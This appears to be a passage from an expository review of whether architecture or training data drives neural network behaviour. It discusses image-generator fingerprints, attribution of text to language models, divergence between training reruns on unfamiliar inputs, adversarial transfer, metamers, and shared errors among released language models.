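Classifiers can also identify which current diffusion model made an image. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small convolutional network on images from 25 diffusion models, all given the same captions. The network classifies patches of 64 by 64 pixels and combines the predictions. It identified the right model 98.9% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, although about ten of the models share one decoder. On images collected in the wild from 27 generators, it was right 95.0% of the time.

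The decoder therefore can't be the only source of the fingerprint, but these results don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in training data and weights, and each used a single set of sampling settings. Livne and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the fingerprint comes from settings such as the number of denoising steps. Their network represented related generators similarly without any information about which were related, but related generators often share weights as well as a design.

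Some closely related models may be much harder to tell apart. *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (Meshram and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which share a decoder and nearly all their weights. Simple classifiers that used pixels or frequency spectra did little better than guessing, but the study had only 1,000 images in total, and a network like the one from Livne and colleagues might do better. Meshram and Chandrasekaran separated the two versions almost perfectly by running the models' own denoisers. This proves that the models differ, but not that the images alone are enough to tell them apart.

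Compression weakens fingerprints, and strong compression can hide the regular patterns entirely. Light JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of Marra and colleagues' matching only from 90.3% to 90.1%. Yu and colleagues compressed images from their ten ProGAN runs much more strongly, and accuracy on faces fell from 99.1% to 8.8%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy recovered to 88.0% after they trained the classifier further on compressed images, so most of the fingerprint had evidently survived in a form the original classifier couldn't recognize.

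The trace of the architecture also survives compression. When its training set included compressed images, Yang and colleagues' classifier identified the architecture of GANs trained on the other dataset 76.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 59.5% when the researchers combined compression with random blurring, cropping, noise and lighting changes.

### How near-identical pictures can have different fingerprints

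Diffusion models with different architectures often produce near-copies from the same starting noise, which seems hard to reconcile with fingerprints that identify models almost perfectly. But a fingerprint can be far too faint to affect whether two pictures look alike. Suppose a generator adds a fixed pattern that changes each pixel by $a$, while the picture's own fine detail varies by a standard deviation of $s$. If a classifier knows the pattern and compares it with all $N$ pixels, the pattern adds up in proportion to $N$, but random detail grows only with $\sqrt N$. The strength of the evidence is therefore about

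$$\frac{a\sqrt N}{s}.$$

With $a=0.1$ on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 and $s=5$, this is about 20 for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the pattern is unmistakable. For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it is only 0.6. These figures are rough because real detail isn't independent from pixel to pixel. But a change of 0.1 per pixel would have almost no effect on the reproducibility score or the pixel comparison that Zhang and colleagues used.

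Livne and colleagues tested whether the fingerprint is separate from the content. They combined the broad shapes and colors of one image with the finest detail from an image by a different generator. As they made the added detail stronger, their classifier more often attributed the combined image to the generator that had supplied the detail. The same happened when the first image was a real photograph or plain gray, and to a lesser extent when they cut the detail into small blocks and shuffled them. The classifier stayed accurate when they removed the broad shapes from ordinary test images, but not when they removed the fine detail.

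Some fingerprints remain when fine detail is removed. When Yu and colleagues shrank the faces from their ten ProGAN runs to 16 by 16 pixels, a classifier still identified the source 87.2% of the time, and at 8 by 8 pixels it did so 67.4% of the time. GANs with different seeds must therefore also differ in broad features such as color and layout. Diffusion models started from the same noise might differ less in these features.

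So fingerprints refute Betker's claim about diffusion models if it is taken literally, to mean that the architecture has no effect on the output, but not if "the same images" means images that look the same to people.

### Naming the language model behind a text

Generated text can also reveal which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on 1,000 others. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time. They also tested four base models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), which have had only pretraining.

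To find out where the differences lie, the researchers altered the responses and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. They used another language model to reword, translate and summarize the responses.

| Version of the text | Five chatbots | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Reworded | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
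| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and lists | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Word choice is clearly distinctive, since the classifier did well even without word order. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall," while Claude often used "according to" and "based on." But the chatbots must also differ in what they include and how they organize it, because accuracy stayed above 90% even after translation replaced all the words.

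Sampling settings seem to explain little of this. When Sun and colleagues generated text from one Llama model with different sampling methods, a classifier choosing between any two methods was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test how much of a model's style comes from its training data, they then finetuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also finetuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen, one on responses written by Llama and the other on responses written by Gemma. A classifier could tell these two apart 98.9% of the time.

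This strongly supports a version of Betker's claim. Two models with different designs and pretraining wrote much more alike after learning from the same text, and two copies of one model wrote quite differently after learning from different text. But "dataset" here mostly means the finetuning data, and pretraining mattered more in Itzhak and colleagues' tests of cognitive biases. Finetuning may influence a model's style more than its judgments.

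The finetuned Llama and Gemma also weren't identical. If the researchers used their usual 1,000 test responses per model, guessing would rarely exceed about 52% accuracy, so the 59.8% accuracy in telling the two models' responses apart reflects a real difference. Without a comparison between runs that differ only in random seed, that difference could come from architecture, pretraining data or the seed.

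Sun and colleagues describe all their language models as transformers, and the models' pretraining data overlap but don't match. Their results therefore can't show whether a classifier could tell a state-space model's text from a transformer's after both had trained on the same corpus. The 8-billion-weight transformer and Mamba-2 that Waleffe and colleagues trained on identical text would suit such a test if someone also trained reruns of each. As in the work by Yang and colleagues, the classifier should learn from some runs and then identify the architecture of others. The result would also depend on the prompts, because short requests might reveal no difference, while a request to repeat a long list of phone numbers would probably identify Mamba-2 immediately.

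## Tests outside the training distribution

Networks that behave alike on ordinary test items may still have learned different rules. Researchers look for such differences by testing networks on inputs unlike the training data. Networks with the same architecture, trained separately, can also behave differently on these inputs.

### Training sentences that fit two rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on sentences that fit two grammatical rules equally well. In one task, the networks learned to turn statements such as "Your zebra does read" into questions such as "Does your zebra read?" A network could do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which is the rule in English, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules conflict on a statement like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle," where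 the English rule gives a question beginning with "Do" and the other rule gives one beginning with "Don't." The training set contained no questions formed from statements like this.

The researchers compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU, which is similar to an LSTM. Some versions had no attention, some attended to input words by position, and others attended by content. The table shows the median share of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary, across 100 runs with different seeds.

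| Recurrent design | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Each median comes from 100 runs, so the random seed is very unlikely to explain differences this large. But individual runs of the same design varied greatly. The simple network with attention by content followed the English rule on anywhere from 17% to 90% of the questions, so comparing only one run of each design could easily have ranked some of them wrongly.

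The LSTM and the GRU differ partly because a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Earlier work had linked this limit to differences in how well networks count, and counting words may make a rule based on word order easier to learn. Imposing the limit on the LSTM with attention by position raised its median from 5% to 43%, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at 98%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%.

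The same designs behaved alike on a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam," the verb should become "swims" to match the subject, "zebra," but a network might match it to the nearest noun and write "swim." Every design in the table that could do the ordinary task tended to match the verb to the nearest noun, and none had a median above 4% for matching it to the subject. An architectural difference that matters a great deal for one ambiguous task may therefore not matter for another.

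Only a network that processed each sentence as a tree of phrases followed the English rule on both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. The researchers supplied the correct tree for every sentence, so this network had more information as well as a different design. With incorrect trees, its medians fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in its text scored only 35% and 0%, so following the rule on both tasks seems to have required both the correct trees and the tree-based design.

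The tree network and an ordinary GRU no longer differed on the question task when the training set included questions that showed which rule was right. Both then chose the right first word every time, whichever rule the researchers had picked. Training on another task can also determine which rule a network follows. A GRU without attention followed the English rule on 4% of the tense sentences when it learned that task alone. That rose to 99% when the network also learned unambiguous question formation and the sentences in both tasks contained auxiliaries. The question data probably helped because they happened to include sentences in which a verb agreed with a distant subject.

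A large body of ordinary text may settle many ambiguities in this way. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, a 2023 paper on how data and architecture affect such biases, cites earlier evidence that pretraining leads sequence-to-sequence models to prefer rules based on sentence structure.

### Reruns that diverge

A natural training set can also fit more than one rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset whose trained models HANS tests for word-overlap shortcuts. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of pairs on average.

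On the HANS pairs that only share words and for which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The best and worst runs must have disagreed on at least half of these pairs. The range was wider, from 0% to 66%, on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor." But the runs didn't diverge on pairs whose first sentence was passive, where they all scored between 0% and 4%.

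These results make the original HANS comparison harder to interpret. BERT led by about 15 points there on pairs that merely share words, but the standard deviation among the 100 BERT runs was 12 points. Still, even the worst of those runs did better than the other three models, which suggests that BERT's design or pretraining gave it some advantage. Confirming this would require rerunning the other models.

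The BERT runs seem to have settled on distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that did well on these HANS pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weights that fit the training data well. Moving between basins means passing through weights that fit it worse, so ordinary training is unlikely to move a network out of the basin it first reaches.

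D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification: a training procedure can return many different models that perform equally well on ordinary test data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ grows according to

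$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission per day and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. It is 0.3 if $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$, and also 0.3 if $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak, the first has 23% of the population infected at once and the second has 40%.

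The researchers found a similar pattern in 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. The researchers also used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two runs disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the same categories.

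Two architectures could thus disagree on half of ObjectNet without differing any more than reruns do. Much of this disagreement reflects low accuracy, which averaged only 25.9%. But reruns evidently still share many mistakes on unfamiliar photographs. They agreed on 49% of the photographs and can both have been right on at most about 26%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

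D'Amour and colleagues compared the effects of changing the random seed and changing the model on two tests of social bias. The first measures how closely a model's tendency to link "he" or "she" with an occupation follows the actual share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 in 100 finetuned versions of BERT that differed only in their seeds. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model. On the second test, StereoSet, which measures stereotypes, scores for five BERTs with different pretraining seeds differed by up to 3.35 points. That is more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

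The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a larger group of runs is more likely to include extreme ones. Even so, they show that a difference of this size between single copies of two architectures is weak evidence that architecture has an effect.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained three recurrent architectures to predict kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds each. The 15 networks had similar scores on ordinary records. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more, and both the architecture and the seed affected how much a network relied on the time of day and those tests.

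McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest making reruns more consistent by using models with stronger inductive biases or training sets that cover more kinds of sentences. If they are right, either the architecture or the data could determine behavior that varies between reruns under ordinary training.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify it. An attacker works out how the network's score for the correct label responds to each pixel, then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The attack transfers if a second network also misclassifies the altered image.

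A short calculation shows why transfer is surprising. Suppose the attacker moves an image a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers network A's score fastest. Network B's score then changes by about

$$-\epsilon\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $g_B$ describes how B's score responds to each pixel, and $\theta$ is the angle between A's and B's responses. The cosine is 1 if the two networks respond to the pixels in the same proportions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. An attack on one network would then have almost no effect on an unrelated one.

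One explanation for transfer is that networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same faint patterns. A dataset may contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice, and an adversarial change can replace the pattern for "dog" with the pattern for "cat." Networks that learned the same patterns would tend to be fooled by the same changes. This explanation fits Yu and colleagues' experiment with planted shortcuts, in which four convolutional networks all relied on patterns too faint for people to see. It also fits Gu and Tresp's finding that networks trained on true labels responded alike to images optimized for one of them, while networks trained on random labels did not.

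Adversarial images that fool one network may not fool another trained on the same data. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that earlier studies found that such images transfer between convolutional networks, but reports that they don't transfer readily between convolutional networks and transformers. The two architectures may learn different faint features from the same photographs, or learn the same ones but rely on them to different degrees.

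A low rate of transfer can also exaggerate the difference between networks. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points in both networks, and an attack lowers that lead by 10 points in the network it was designed for. If the other network is equally sensitive and the cosine is 0.3, its lead falls by 3 points and the attack succeeds. If the cosine is 0.1, its lead falls by 1 point and the attack fails, even though the networks are still much more similar than chance would make them.

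An input shift that harms one network can fail to transfer to another, even when the two differ only in random seed. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network whose first layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. Two copies with different seeds had the same error on ordinary inputs, but a small shift calculated to harm one copy roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the other's. Because their first layers were random and fixed, the copies couldn't learn the same features from the data, so the explanation that transfer comes from shared learned features doesn't apply to them. Tests of transfer between architectures should therefore also measure the rate of transfer between two runs of one architecture, as a baseline.

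### Images built to separate two networks

Instead of waiting for two networks to disagree, researchers can construct an image that forces them to. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a method that starts with random noise and gradually changes the pixels until two networks classify the image differently. For example, a program could look for an image $x$ with a high value of

$$\min\big(p_A(\text{cat}\mid x),\;p_B(\text{dog}\mid x)\big)$$

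where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two networks' probabilities. The smaller probability can reach 90% only if network A is confident that the image shows a cat and network B is equally confident that it shows a dog. The method needs no correct label. Researchers can also show the image to people, whose answer can't match both networks.

Ordinary test sets can easily miss such differences. If two networks disagree on one natural photograph in 100,000, a test with 10,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no disagreement. An optimizer can search for disagreements directly, including among images that no camera would produce. A disagreement found this way proves that the networks differ somewhere, but not that the difference matters in ordinary use. Two training runs of one architecture would probably also yield controversial images, so a researcher interested in architecture should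 compare how easily the search succeeds for pairs with the same architecture and pairs with different architectures.

Metamers reveal what a network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start with a natural image $x_0$ and some random noise $x$. They then adjust the noise to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_k(x_0)\rVert}$$

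where $f_k$ is the list of numbers that the network computes at stage $k$. The network's weights stay fixed. Once the two lists match, every later stage also matches, so the network gives the altered noise the same label as the natural image.

Suppose one network's first stage averages two neighboring pixels, while another network's uses only the left one. Brightness values of 5 and 5 have the same average as 9 and 1, so the first network can't tell the two pairs apart, which makes them metamers for that network. The second network receives 5 from one pair and 9 from the other. On natural photographs, where neighboring pixels are usually similar, the two networks would behave almost identically.

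Feather and colleagues made metamers for five image classifiers trained on ImageNet. These are images generated to produce nearly the same activations at a given stage of a network as a natural image does. When people sorted the metamers into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Each network recognized its own metamers as easily as the original photographs. People's accuracy on a network's metamers was strongly correlated with other networks' accuracy on them. The researchers conclude that each network learns to ignore some differences between images that other networks do not, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore.

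That conclusion is evidence against identical behavior, but the peculiarities could come from the random seed, the training procedure or the architecture. Training on adversarial images made the metamers considerably easier for people to recognize, while training on Stylized ImageNet, which reduces a network's reliance on texture, had no detectable effect.

Architecture also seems to matter. The researchers tested two modified versions of AlexNet, one that smooths its internal signals before shrinking them and one that begins with fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex. Both resisted adversarial changes about equally well, but people recognized the first version's metamers more easily. Comparing these results with repeated training runs of the same design would still be useful, especially to see whether those networks recognize one another's metamers.

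### Unfamiliar inputs on which networks agree

Networks don't always behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of classifiers gave the same label on ordinary test images and on altered or newly collected ones. They used at least 150 models for most of these tests, including many convolutional designs and vision transformers. On six of the eight shifts in their main comparison, agreement on the new images followed almost exactly from agreement on the ordinary ones:

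$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{ordinary}})+b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift. Pairs with different architectures fell on the same line as the other pairs. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, $a$ was 0.870 and $b$ was −0.239, and the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

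A gap between architectures can therefore widen on unfamiliar images even if architecture has no additional effect there. Suppose two reruns agree on 95% of ordinary images and two architectures agree on 92%. The formula predicts that the reruns will agree on about 88% of foggy images and the architectures on about 84%. The gap grows from 3 points to nearly 5 (before rounding), but the difference on ordinary images explains the whole increase.

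This is good evidence that moderate changes to photographs don't make architectures suddenly behave differently. However, architecture could still have a small additional effect even when one line fits a wide range of pairs. The line also fit poorly on two of the eight shifts, explaining only 23% of the variation for cancer tissue images and 42% for wildlife camera photographs. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary tissue images could have very different accuracy on the new ones, although this doesn't show whether the design or the seed was responsible.

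Very unfamiliar inputs can even make a network's predictions more uniform. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted toward the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training examples, so each of ten equally common labels would get 10%.

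A typical layer computes $W\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the signal from the previous layer, $W$ contains the weights and $b$ contains the biases, which don't change with the input. Kang and colleagues found that $W\phi(x)$ tends to shrink in the later layers when the input is unfamiliar. The biases then dominate the output, and in trained networks they produce something close to the best constant guess.

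The tests covered eight datasets and included ResNets, a VGG-style network and a transformer. The main experiments used only one architecture per dataset, so they don't show that different architectures move toward the same prediction at the same rate. A further analysis on CIFAR-10 found similar internal trends in AlexNet and a ResNet.

Even if two networks' probabilities drift in the same way, the networks may not choose the same label. If one network's top two labels are "cat" at 10.2% and "dog" at 10.1%, and the other network has them reversed, their probabilities are almost identical but their answers differ. Two networks can therefore become more alike in their probabilities while agreeing less often on the most likely label.

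Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images of handwritten digits pushed predictions away from the constant guess, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces. The noise made a network trained to estimate age predict higher ages, and the researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore push predictions away from the constant guess when they strongly activate a learned feature, and toward it when they activate very little.

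### Which unfamiliar inputs separate architectures

Architectures differ most clearly on unfamiliar inputs that require something one design makes difficult. In the copying tests by Jelassi and colleagues, for example, a fixed-size memory limits every run of Mamba or an LSTM on long strings, regardless of seed. Inpainting is probably another case, because Zhang and colleagues found that U-Nets and transformers agreed less with each other than with models of their own type.

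Inputs in which two learned cues conflict are less reliable for this purpose. They can reveal a real effect of architecture, as the question task did, but reruns of the same design may differ almost as much as different designs do. The same caution applies to images optimized to fool or separate particular networks. Networks also usually disagree more on foggy images and new photographs of familiar objects, but mostly by the amount predicted from their agreement on ordinary images.

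## Shared errors among released language models

Researchers trained most of the networks discussed so far for experiments. Studies of released language models can cover hundreds of models, including some that people use every day, but they seldom show why two models behave alike. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and their training data overlap and are mostly undisclosed. Many developers also finetune on similar instructions or on another model's answers.

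### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used answers that two public leaderboards had collected from many models. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, while those on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, have four.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
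| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face shared errors more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Some of this excess may arise because certain wrong options look plausible.

A few pairs of models gave almost identical answers. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the two may have an undisclosed connection.

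The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to the agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and the architectures of many models were unknown.

Agreement also varied with accuracy. By the regression's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often than an average pair on Hugging Face and 14 points more often on HELM. Two models that are each one standard deviation less accurate agree about 8 points less often than an average pair on HELM, but only 0.4 points less often on Hugging Face. The least similar pairs on Hugging Face have one strong and one weak model, so part of the effect there seems to come from the models having similar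 accuracy, whether high or low.

Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 3% of questions, and strong models all give the correct answer to those questions. If two strong models are both marked wrong on the same 7% of questions, the faulty questions alone guarantee that they give matching answers on at least 43% of those. For two weaker models that are both marked wrong on the same 30%, the faulty questions can add at most 10 percentage points to the agreement rate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, which is too few to distinguish between the explanations.

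Models can also give the same wrong answers because they guess the same way. If two models choose option A whenever they are unsure, their errors will match even if they share no false beliefs. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so letter preferences probably don't explain most of the agreement on the leaderboards.

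Models can share so many errors that a majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

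*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes shared errors to the training data. It tested models from four companies on features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they overestimated how common some features were and underestimated others, and these features were the same across models. The paper argues that web text must be the cause because it is the only important thing the models have in common. But the models may also have similar architectures, since leading language models are mostly variations on the transformer.

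### What "the same architecture" means

The 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for architecture are weak evidence that design matters. On Hugging Face, a model's architecture is the name of the software class that runs it, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Many of the 349 models are versions of Llama or Qwen that different people finetuned. Two finetuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B have the same architecture, but they also have the same pretraining data and starting weights. The regression can count them as coming from different companies because different people uploaded them.

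The label can also group models that have little else in common. Falcon3-10B and DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model both have the Llama label, although different organizations developed them. Related models can have different labels. At least two finetuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 have the Mistral label, while Microsoft's own versions have a Phi-3 label.

The architecture effect therefore probably reflects the models' common ancestry more than their design. It also provides very little evidence about state-space models, because nearly all the labels belong to transformers.

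### Similarity among more capable models

Goel and colleagues reduced the problem of common ancestry by comparing only models from different developers. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with others in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and in most of 23 reasoning tasks from another benchmark.

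Greater confidence can raise CAPA by itself, but the trend remained when the researchers considered only each model's top answer and when they measured error consistency instead. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, and slightly higher on the hardest, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction datasets. That would fit the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which Llama and Gemma wrote much more alike after finetuning on the same dialogues. Greater confidence among instruction-tuned models could also explain some of the steeper trend, since Goel and colleagues compared the two types of model using CAPA.

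More recent models also share many errors across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. On one set of response pairs, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and judges with openly available weights was only 0.07.

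A gap in accuracy limits how high that correlation can be, but if one judge is right 90% of the time and another 70%, their errors can still have a correlation of about 0.5. On a second set of response pairs, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy. GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors with one another than the open judges did, while the Gemini models shared about as many as the open judges. So accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, and the paper doesn't identify the cause. If both groups consist of transformers that learned from much of the same web text, those similarities alone aren't enough to produce closely matching errors.

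### Falcon Mamba and the Falcon transformer

Goel and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons of released models with clearly different architectures. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has released a state-space model, Falcon3 Mamba, and a transformer, Falcon3, each with about 7 billion weights. Goel and colleagues compared these with each other and with two transformers from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows CAPA for each pair, first for the base models and then for the instruction-tuned versions.

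| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than factors such as training data and finetuning. The base models give some support for this, because the two most similar ones have different architectures but come from the same developer.

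The rest of the table, however, suggests that architecture matters more than the maker. In every case, Llama and Mistral are more than twice as similar to the Falcon transformer as to Falcon Mamba. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer is also more similar to both of them than to Falcon Mamba. If the maker mattered more, the two Falcon models should have remained the most similar pair.

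Accuracy doesn't seem to explain this, because Llama's accuracy is about as close to Falcon Mamba's as to the Falcon transformer's. In the Hugging Face data that Kim and colleagues used, the instruction-tuned Falcon Mamba scored 34%, Llama 37% and the Falcon transformer 41%.

But the table doesn't prove that architecture is the cause either. Each number comes from a single pair of models, without error bars or reruns. The values are also small, so differences in confidence could change them a lot. Waleffe and colleagues found that state-space models needed more training to connect an answer with its letter, so Falcon Mamba might differ from the transformers partly in how it handles the multiple-choice format.

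The two Falcon models may not have had the same training data. The technical report *Falcon Mamba* gives 5.8 trillion tokens for the original model. A catalogue page, LLM Reference's *Falcon Mamba Models by Technology Innovation Institute (TII)*, reports that the version compared here was trained on 1.5 trillion more. Neither source shows that the Falcon transformer was trained on the same text. Calculating CAPA for Waleffe and colleagues' transformer and Mamba-2 would avoid this problem.

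### Errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 568 questions with known outcomes, Spiro defined each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

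Some of the events dated back to 2019, so their outcomes could have been in the models' training data. After Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence, the average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78. This filter doesn't remove questions whose outcomes were in the training data of only one or two models.

A more serious problem is that the same outcome enters both errors, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts have little in common. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give an average probability of 64% to whatever turns out to be true. Their forecasts also vary around that average, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They would be about as accurate as the three language models, with an average squared error of 0.17 compared with 0.16 to 0.18. The correlation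 between their errors would be

$$\frac{0.36^2}{0.36^2+0.20^2}\approx 0.76,$$

although neither forecaster has any bias that the other shares, beyond caution.

Equally accurate forecasters whose forecasts varied more would be less correlated, so the models may still share some biases. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings have a similar problem. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from each model's score, so any error in that rating counts as an error shared by every model.

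All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that language models inherited such biases from human writing. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated the likelihood of events in much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. But this correlation covers only five topics, and it too depends on subtracting many of the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts.

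### Open-ended writing

Models may also converge when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used another model to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how similar the lists were. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

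Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began part of an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our." Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that responses to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two answers to the same request naturally share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for unrelated responses is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20%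 and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

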